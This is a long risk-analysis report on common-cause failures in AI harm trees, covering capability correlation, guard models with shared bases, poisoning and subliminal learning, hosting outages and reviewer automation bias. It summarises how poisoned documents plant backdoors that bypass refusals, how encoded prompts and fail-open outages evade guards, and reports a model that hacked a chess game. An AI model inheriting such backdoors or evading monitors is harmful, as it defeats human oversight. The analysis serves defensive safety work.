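Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the model behind it is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak model succeeds at each step with probability 0.1 and the strong one with probability 0.5. For either model, the steps are independent of each other.

Each step succeeds 30% of the time on average, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. The correct method is to calculate the whole attack for each model and then average the results:

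½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ = 0.0156.

That is 6.4 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the strong model. The average success rate is accurate only for the first step. An attack that has got through step one is 83% likely to be using the strong model, so step two succeeds 43% of the time instead of 30%. By the fourth step, the success rate is almost 50%.

If the five events are alternative routes and the attacker needs only one to work, the error reverses.

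| | Weak model | Strong model | Average of the two | Using average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps must succeed | 0.00001 | 0.031 | 0.0156 | 0.0024 |
| Any one of five routes is enough | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Capability plays the same part here as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Multiplying averages makes the result too low by a factor of 1.4 for an attack with two steps, 2.3 for three, 6.4 for five and 83 for ten. The error grows this much even though the phi between any two steps is only 0.19, which an analyst might reasonably ignore.

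### A better model or an uncertain one

"Equally likely to be weak or strong" could mean that half of attackers use each model, or that they all use the same model and the analyst doesn't know how good it is. A single attack has a 0.0156 chance of success either way, but the two cases differ over many attacks. If each of 100 attackers is independently equally likely to have either model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. If they all share one model of unknown strength, it is 48%, because there is an even chance that the model is weak, in which case practically all of them fail.

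Testing helps only with the second case. Ten trials of a single step would usually show whether the model succeeds about half the time or about a tenth of the time, and the analyst could then replace 0.0156 with 0.031 or 0.00001. No amount of testing would remove the mixture of attackers in the first case.

If a developer actually replaces the weak model with the strong one, each step becomes five times as likely to succeed and the whole attack 3,125 times as likely. The average over the two models, 0.0156, is far too high before the change and half the true figure after it. Such changes come quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, describes the pace of development as "extraordinary".

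Risk analysts call the dependence that comes from not knowing a shared quantity a state-of-knowledge correlation. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan drew attention to it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). The earlier pair of safeguards whose miss rates were either both 5% or both 15% is an example. If two events share one uncertain probability, p, the expected chance of both has the same form as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but the variance now measures the analyst's doubt about p:

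mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

The square of the best estimate falls further below the true expectation as that doubt grows. Suppose engineers describe a small failure probability with a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for such estimates. If their 90% range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, the true expectation is 1.6 times the square of the best estimate. If the range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the true expectation is seven times the square.

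A simulation can easily leave out this dependence. The software typically draws a random probability for each basic event from the range the analyst set, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws the five steps separately in the two-model example, the results average 0.0024. If it draws the model's capability once per run and uses it for all five steps, they average 0.0156. Separate draws also make the worst case appear less often, with all five steps getting the high value in one run in 32 instead of half the runs.

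### How closely capabilities move together

The two-model example assumes that each model is either strong at every step or weak at every step. Researchers test a similar idea when they check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models (its description of the method gives 15). Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

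*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on July 6, 2026. The main sample was 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance; in random data of the same size, it would rarely exceed 15%. The second component was smaller than the cut-off Zhu had set from random data.

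That 79.4% is largely the average correlation in another form. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation, r, the first component would capture

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With 12 benchmarks and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives the first component 81% of the variance. It also shows that small sets of benchmarks inflate this percentage, because even if the benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would capture 25% of the variance with four benchmarks but only 8% with 12.

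Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks with tools, which resemble the steps of a cyberattack more than exam questions do. These four do not measure a separate ability, according to the test Zhu had chosen in advance. However, several factors together predicted scores on them slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. This advantage held for linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

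Results from other samples are broadly similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed how over 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor, which rises steadily with model size, and a smaller factor for each benchmark.

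These studies provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Haznitrama and colleagues also used Artificial Analysis's scores, and many of the models that Hardy and colleagues studied are slightly altered copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating such copies as separate models makes results look more precise than they are.

### Is the general factor weakening?

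A harm tree for future models can treat capability as a shared cause only if different capabilities remain correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that they have begun to become less correlated. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, the first component's share of the variance differed between periods.

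| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last drop to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That may be right, but four models are too few to tell, as Krakauer acknowledges. A single unusual model could produce the drop. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share fell only from a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 to 93.3% at the end. Zhu's July 2026 sample, which is much larger and uses harder benchmarks, still has one dominant component.

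Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This result is mostly arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore little evidence that models trade one skill for another.

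Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides better evidence of specialisation. Its first component captures only about half of the variance, though this figure isn't comparable with Zhu's because the analysis used estimates for missing scores. A second component, on the border of statistical significance, separates models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

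Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so raising it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because developers invest in all of them. Today's benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a harm tree when a developer changes what it trains its models to do. In a contingent world, a company could stop training its models on hacking-related tasks, and they would stop getting better at the cyberattack steps while their other scores kept rising.

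Hardy and colleagues found one case where skills moved in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark but worse on the one specific to an informal reasoning benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues report that models' scores on visual puzzles barely correlated (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. But they tested at most ten models on the puzzles, so the true correlation could easily be 0.6.

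### From benchmark scores to attack steps

Including models released years apart inflates these correlations, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI notes this about its own figures. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu also fitted a three-factor model, in which the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that benchmarks share. This fell to 59.6% after adjusting for release date, though the margin of error on the fall includes zero. Krakauer's five-benchmark figure fell from 90% to 77% after a similar adjustment.

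Whether to remove the time trend depends on what the tree is for. To estimate how risk will change between this year's models and next year's, an analyst should leave the trend in, because it raises the chance of success at every step together. An analyst who is unsure how good one current model is should compare it with models of the same age and use the lower correlation.

The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate how general the factor is. Developers train for the tests that customers and journalists watch, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Few of these tests cover what an attacker does away from the model, such as recruiting an accomplice or handling dangerous materials. Zhu also notes that the analysis cannot show whether leaderboard scores predict performance on real professional tasks. It is equally unclear whether they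 predict success in real attacks, where a defender may notice early steps and block a later one.

Much of the error remains even when the correlation is below 1. Suppose each of the five attack steps has its own success rate, either 0.1 or 0.5, and the rates of any two steps have correlation r across models. In one simple version, the average step succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.2√r on a generally strong model and 0.3 − 0.2√r on a generally weak one.

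| Correlation between the steps' levels | Chance that all five steps succeed | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| 0.43 (Krakauer's last period) | 0.0075 | 3.1 times |
| 0.79 (Zhu) | 0.0125 | 5.1 times |
| 1 | 0.0156 | 6.4 times |

The correlations in the table come from benchmark scores, so the table shows only how sensitive the estimate is to correlation between steps. Even the lowest published correlation triples the estimate obtained by assuming the steps are independent.

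The gap between the strong and weak levels matters more than the correlation. If the two success rates were 0.29 and 0.31 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, multiplying averages would be wrong by only 1%, even if the steps moved together perfectly. Factor analyses cannot measure this gap because they first rescale every benchmark to have the same spread. The 79.4% figure is therefore a reason to expect the steps to rise together, but an analyst cannot put it into a tree and has to test the steps themselves to find the size of the rise.

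### Capability and the safeguards

A more capable model may also change how well the safeguards work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, examines monitors, which review an AI agent's actions or written reasoning and try to block harmful actions before they take effect. AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of such oversight would probably erode without intervention. Its staff have since tested new models before release to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the staff had expected.

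However, the time that AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold while models were becoming more capable. The monitor improves too, because it is typically another frontier AI agent, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But a better monitor may not be more independent, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

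These findings concern different safeguards, so they don't contradict each other. Jailbreaks mainly test refusals and classifiers, which developers have worked hard to strengthen, while Taylor and colleagues studied whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent. Successive models also differ in training, so neither trend proves that capability itself is the cause. An analyst needs a separate miss rate for each level of capability, whether or not the cause is known.

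Suppose the five-step attack must also get past a monitor that misses 5% of attacks by the weak model and 20% of attacks by the strong one. Multiplying the averages gives a success probability of 0.125 × 0.0024, or 0.0003. Calculating the probability for each model separately and then averaging gives 0.0031, about ten times as high. If the monitor instead misses 20% of the weak model's attacks and 5% of the strong one's, the result is 0.0008. The average miss rate is the same, but almost every attack that reaches the monitor comes from the strong model, so the result depends almost entirely on the miss rate for that model.

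### Putting a capability node in the tree

An analyst can account for this shared cause by adding a node for the model's capability above all the events that depend on it. The analyst chooses a few capability levels, estimates each dependent event's probability at each level, calculates the tree once per level, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each level is. Events that do not depend on the model, such as whether a bank notices a stolen payment, keep the same probability at every level. Some published risk models already use a benchmark score as this node.

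Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a convenient formula. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores to

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. An attack step can have a difficulty too, which an analyst would estimate by testing several models on it.

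In the next table, the difficulties are invented and a is 2 for every step. The second model is 0.55 units more capable than the first, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much the best models were improving each year in late 2025.

| Step | Difficulty | Success at capability 2.00 | Success at capability 2.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | 1.5 | 73% | 89% |
| Write the phishing message | 2.0 | 50% | 75% |
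| Exploit a flaw | 2.0 | 50% | 75% |
| Move through the network | 2.5 | 27% | 52% |
| Steal the data unnoticed | 3.0 | 12% | 29% |
| **Whole attack** | | **0.6%** | **7.6%** |

The whole attack becomes 13 times as likely, although no single step becomes two and a half times as likely. An analyst who updated only the last step, perhaps because it looked like the bottleneck, would put the probability of the whole attack at 1.4%.

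The same node can represent uncertainty about the current model's capability. If that capability is equally likely to be 1.7, 2.0 or 2.3, the attack's average chance of success is 1.1%. Multiplying the steps' average probabilities gives 0.65%, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. With this moderate uncertainty, the error is much smaller than in the two-model example. The analyst should narrow the range when test results arrive and recalculate the tree, including the safeguards' miss rates, for each new model.

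The steps that are hardest for current models are also the hardest to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. Overestimating a step's difficulty makes the step look safer than it is. If the true difficulty of the last step were 2.5 instead of 3.0, the first model's chance of completing the attack would rise from 0.6% to 1.3%.

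A single capability number also doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A score from coding and hacking tests therefore suits the node better than a general index when the attack is mostly coding. If some steps need a clearly different skill, such as interpreting photographs of a building, the analyst can give them a second node and let the two skill levels be correlated.

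## Records of shared base models, training data and suppliers

A weakness in a base model can carry over to every safeguard built from it, so an analyst looking for common causes can start with what developers publish about their safeguards' origins. These records show only that safeguards share a base model, not that the model has a weakness, that the weakness survived later training, or that two safeguards miss the same requests because of it.

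### Which guard models share a base

| Guard model | Developer | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 |
| ShieldGemma 2, for images | Google | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3, instruction-tuned |
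| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss |

Each of these guards comes from a family that also includes chat models, so a developer can easily end up using a guard from the same family as the model it checks. How closely the two models are related varies.

A guard and a chatbot can share the same base weights. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that adds small trained modules, called adapters, to an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the chatbot is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two differ only in the adapters. A probe depends on the chatbot more directly, because it classifies the chatbot's own activations. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes added little to Llama 2's own refusals, possibly because the probe and the refusal training rely on the same internal signal.

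More often, the developer copies the weights and then changes them. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA (2025), which hosts the guard. Meta removed Scout's routed experts, which are groups of weights that Scout uses selectively. The guard has the same vision encoder as Scout, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, so an image that the encoder misreads could mislead both models. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard that blends two fine-tuned versions with the original instruct model. The blend helps the guard follow instructions, but it could bring back weaknesses that the fine-tuning had reduced.

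Buying from another company doesn't guarantee a different base model. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) name the same Gemma 3 checkpoint as the base. A developer who puts NVIDIA's guard around a Gemma 3 chatbot therefore has two suppliers but only one model family. According to *Opir* (2026), NVIDIA's first guard, Aegis, was a further-trained version of Meta's Llama Guard. *TRACE* lists a later NVIDIA guard built on Llama 3.1. A customer who upgraded from this later guard to the 2026 model would have changed base models while staying with the same vendor.

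Qwen models are especially common. Winkler, in *Qwen3.5 family*, writes that the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are almost a monoculture. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the Chinese company Sangfor runs in production. All seven versions of the guard use the same small Qwen3 model.

### Shared training data

Guards with different base models may still have learned from the same examples. The research institute Ai2 released the dataset WildGuardMix along with WildGuard, a guard based on a Mistral model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes smaller guards trained on that dataset, with Llama Guard 3 as their teacher. The adapter-based guard on Llama 3.1 also has a version trained on WildGuardMix. If WildGuardMix labels some type of harmful request as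 safe, all of these guards could learn the mistake.

Labels can also come from other models. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, had several Qwen models vote on preliminary labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, then used another Qwen model to correct errors. The votes matched human labels well, with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But any type of harm that most Qwen models miss could pass through both steps. Some of the training data for NVIDIA's Gemma-based guard also came from Qwen models. People labelled most of the data, but Qwen models wrote some of the example answers and all of the reasoning traces, and one helped label the synthetic examples.

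A guard model can also pass its mistakes to the model it guards. Alibaba's team trained a chat model with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward signal, which made the model safer in their tests. But if the guard misclassifies some harmful answers as safe, the training does not penalize the chat model for giving them. Using Qwen3Guard as that model's output filter would then put the same mistake in two layers.

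When two safeguards share only a developer, the most likely common cause of failure is the developer's written policy. If the policy leaves out a type of harm, refusal training and a classifier will both allow it, however different the models are.

Published scores rarely show whether this sharing makes safeguards fail together. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares each guard model with its base model. Given several content policies at once, the larger guard classified 46.3% of inputs correctly under every policy, and its base model 32.5%. The guard was therefore wrong under at least one policy on 53.7% of inputs, and the base model on 67.5%. By the Fréchet bounds, both were wrong on between 21.2% and 53.7% of inputs. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 36.2%. OpenAI has the data to calculate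 the actual figure, but the report gives only the separate scores.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

A person who wants to plant a defect in many models could put it in text that the models' developers are likely to collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text that would take. The team came mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents trained a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor.

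The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. It worked in the largest models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The team also tested a backdoor that bypasses a safeguard instead of producing gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary benchmark of harmful requests would not have revealed the backdoor.

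These results make poisoned data a credible common cause of failure in models of different sizes that train on the same web pages. However, Souly and colleagues poisoned each model directly. They did not test whether a chatbot and a guard built from one poisoned base would both fail, so an analyst still needs the probability that a guard inherits the defect.

Some evidence suggests that later training weakens the effect of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models picked up a preference from planted public comments that favoured one of two rivals. After instruction tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A mild preference may fade faster than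 a backdoor, and even the larger of these models are small by current standards.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the data for harmful content may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 as "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

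Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether a shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a family of open models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer between Qwen and Llama after training on a million number sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, and varied what the teacher and student had in common.

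| Experiment | Teacher and student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Both Qwen | Student names cats in 57% to 80% of answers |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen and Llama | A few percent, up from 0 in 1,000 |
| Tang and colleagues | Same Pythia model | 97% of students beat every control, by a median of 35.3 points |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points |
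| Tang and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo | 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points |

(Controls are students that learned from a teacher without the trait. In the last three rows, the medians cover only the students that beat every control, and the points measure the gain in the probability of naming the animal.)

A shared base makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can still occur between models with different bases. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, including long runs that damaged the Pythia students' general language ability, so the percentages in the last three rows are not rates to expect in practice.

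The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues' Qwen student, trained to prefer wolves, named them 50.4% of the time when given the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time when that prompt was empty. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter, so they call it an artifact. That word is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer when updating all the weights of one small model, but the effect does depend on training settings.

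Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred traits closer to a safety failure than harmless animal preferences are, always between models with the same base. One teacher model cheated at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game. A student trained only on numbers this teacher generated tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names, so even a behaviour with a trigger can pass through unrelated data.

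None of these experiments tested whether a guard can inherit a tendency to overlook some kind of harm. Ordinary labelling errors are a more obvious way this could happen, because a guard whose teacher labels a harmful request as safe is trained on that wrong label.

Records that models differ can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues wanted to use a public set of Pythia models that supposedly started from different random weights. They found that the models had all started from the same weights, so they had to train replacements.

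### When a supplier fails

A failure at a hosting company can disable several services and their safeguards within minutes. For a harm tree, it matters whether each safeguard then blocks everything (fails closed) or lets everything through (fails open).

On November 18, 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, left many people unable to reach ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare reported that the fault began in a safeguard, its bot detector. A database change had doubled the size of a file the detector used, and the software that read the file crashed because the file exceeded a size limit. Core traffic was badly disrupted for about three hours. Some older servers kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. In both cases the detector failed closed, meaning that it blocked traffic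 instead of letting it through unchecked.

In an earlier outage, one supplier's fault made one safeguard fail closed and left another partly open. On June 12, 2025, a faulty policy update crashed the system that checks requests to Google Cloud's services, and those services rejected requests around the world. A storage system at Cloudflare that relied partly on an outside cloud provider also failed. For about two and a half hours, Cloudflare's AI-hosting service answered no requests, and its login service turned away anyone whose identity it had to check. To avoid blocking real visitors, Cloudflare relaxed its test for telling people from bots, which allowed single-use passes to be reused.

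Neither outage is evidence that an AI content filter let harmful answers through, since people can't get harmful answers from a chatbot they can't reach. The risk arises when a developer hosts the chatbot and its guards in different places and lets answers through when a guard doesn't respond. Suppose two such guards share a host that is down for three hours a year, or 0.03% of the time. If 1% of harmful requests normally get past both guards, the outage raises that average only to about 1.03%, but an attacker who waits for the outage faces neither guard.

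### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model employers who rank job candidates using either their own private judgement or a common algorithm. The algorithm may be more accurate than any one employer, so each has a reason to adopt it. But when all of them do, they lose the benefit of independent opinions, and the average quality of their hires can fall. In the model, this can happen without a sudden shock that makes the shared algorithm fail, which was the focus of earlier worries about monoculture.

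For safeguards, the effect depends on the gate. Suppose a shared guard misses 5% of harmful requests, while guards that two companies build separately miss 8% each and fail independently. (These figures are invented.)

| | Both use the shared guard | Separate guards |
|---|---|---|
| A request must get past both guards in one stack | 5% | 0.64% |
| A request needs to get past either company's guard | 5% | 15.4% |

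The shared guard is almost eight times worse inside a stack. It is three times better across two competing products, because an attacker no longer has a weaker guard, or even just a different one, to try. But whatever gets past the guard at one company also gets past it at the other.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components make systems fail the same people. They divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data consistently raised this ratio. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. An analyst could calculate the same ratio for safeguards by dividing their joint miss rate by the product of their separate miss rates. A shared base model is a reason to test two safeguards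 together, but it doesn't establish how correlated their failures are.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. If the same is true of guards, a developer may be able to choose a second guard that makes different mistakes without accepting a higher miss rate.

The best argument for a shared base is that many people can test it and one repair can help them all. Sangfor's guard is a modest example. Between April and June 2026, the company monitored live traffic for threats that got past it. The company chose six of them, including role-play and requests in classical Chinese, and trained a new version against each. If every customer had built a separate guard, each would have had to find and fix the same gaps.

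That advantage depends on repairs reaching everyone. A supplier that hosts a guard can update it for all its customers at once, but a downloaded copy doesn't change. If Google fixed a weakness in Gemma 3, NVIDIA's guard would keep the old weights until NVIDIA retrained it. The weakness would then be public while some products still had it.

Guards built on different base models can still share some causes of failure, such as the encoded prompts in *TRACE*. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, one of the strongest guards in that benchmark, had an F1 score of about 86% overall for judging final answers, but only 35% when the prompt was encoded. PolyGuard-8B, from another team, scored 30% on those encoded cases.

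### A register of candidate common causes

The table lists conditions that could make several safeguards fail at once. Modeling one of these conditions as a basic event requires numbers for how often it occurs and how often each safeguard fails when it does.

| Common cause | Safeguards exposed | How often it occurs | What happens when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model doesn't recognise a type of harm | Refusal, guards and probes from that base | Not measured | Not measured separately from other causes |
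| Someone poisons widely used training data | Any model that trains on it | Not measured | 250 documents were enough in experiments; inheritance by guards not measured |
| A teacher model passes on a hidden trait | Mainly students with the same base | Not measured | Strong transfer in some experiments, none in others |
| A shared dataset or labelling model calls a harm safe | Every guard that learns from it | Overall agreement with human labels measured for Qwen3Guard | Not measured |
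| An attacker encodes the request | Guards with different bases | Depends on the attacker | Large falls in accuracy in *TRACE* |
| The written policy leaves out a type of harm | All safeguards that follow it | Not measured | Likely to defeat all of them |
| A hosting or network company fails | Everything it hosts | Dated outages, but no rate for safeguards | Depends on whether each safeguard fails open |

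No row has both numbers. Hosting failures come closest to having a measured frequency because companies publish the dates and lengths of outages. An analyst could calculate a rate from one supplier's complete history, but not from two outages that are well known because they were so large. The laboratory results on poisoning show that an attack can work, but not how many people are attempting one.

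The analyst can still use the register to decide which causes to model as separate events and which safeguards to place them under. If an event's frequency is unknown, trying a low and a high value is better than leaving the event out.

A researcher could make a first measurement for the top row with existing products, by running harmful answers from a Gemma 3 chatbot and a Qwen3 chatbot through both NVIDIA's Gemma-based guard and Qwen3Guard. If each guard does relatively worse on answers from its own family, the shared base is a likely reason. A guard that was better overall would miss less in both sets, and if one chatbot's answers were harder to judge, both guards would miss more of them. NVIDIA's use of Qwen-written training data would blur the comparison somewhat, so failing to find the pattern would be weaker evidence than finding it.

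## Studies of human reviewers who rely on AI tools

A human reviewer who works with AI tools can repeat the tools' errors, even though the reviewer shares no weights with an AI model and may look like the most independent safeguard in a harm tree. The tree therefore needs the reviewer's miss rate on the harmful cases that the AI missed, which few experiments report.

### Four arrows to the reviewer

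The refusal training, the output classifier and the human reviewer in the three-safeguard example each miss 10% of harmful requests. An analyst can draw an arrow for each way the reviewer depends on AI. The factor at the tail of an arrow changes the probability at its head.

| How the reviewer uses AI | Arrow | Effect on the reviewer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the answers that the classifier flags | Classifier's verdict → reviewer's queue | 100% on answers it does not flag |
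| Reads a summary written by AI | Summary → reviewer's evidence | Close to 100% when the summary leaves out the harm |
| Sees the classifier's recommendation | Classifier's verdict → reviewer's judgement | Depends on how far the reviewer trusts it |
| Drafts the judgement with a similar model | Shared base model → classifier and reviewer's draft | Depends on how much of the draft the reviewer checks |

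The first two arrows appeared in earlier examples and need little research. The other two depend on how people behave.

AI can also influence reviewers without advising them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes tools that sort mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer. A radiologist who gets a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how suspicious an image must look before they flag it. A reviewer's miss rate on ordinary traffic may therefore differ from their miss rate on the cases a classifier sends them.

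### Reading mammograms when the AI is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem the tool did not flag. Errors of omission matter more at an AND gate, where harm gets through only if both the AI and the reviewer miss it.

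*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often breast screening readers miss cancers that an AI tool has also missed. Ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the tool.

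Trust in the tool may not explain the whole rise. Every reader worked without AI first, and in the second round, with AI, they also called back fewer of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged. Readers who followed the tool would have called back more of them. The readers may have become less willing to call anyone back, or low scores may have reassured them, because the tool marked areas that scored as little as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers flagged it without AI, and two flagged it with AI.

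Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less. For cancers that the tool missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47, which is a small drop compared with the large fall in detection.

Experience seems to help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

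| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, so their trust in the fictitious product was real. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the wrong suggestions made the radiologists' readings. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

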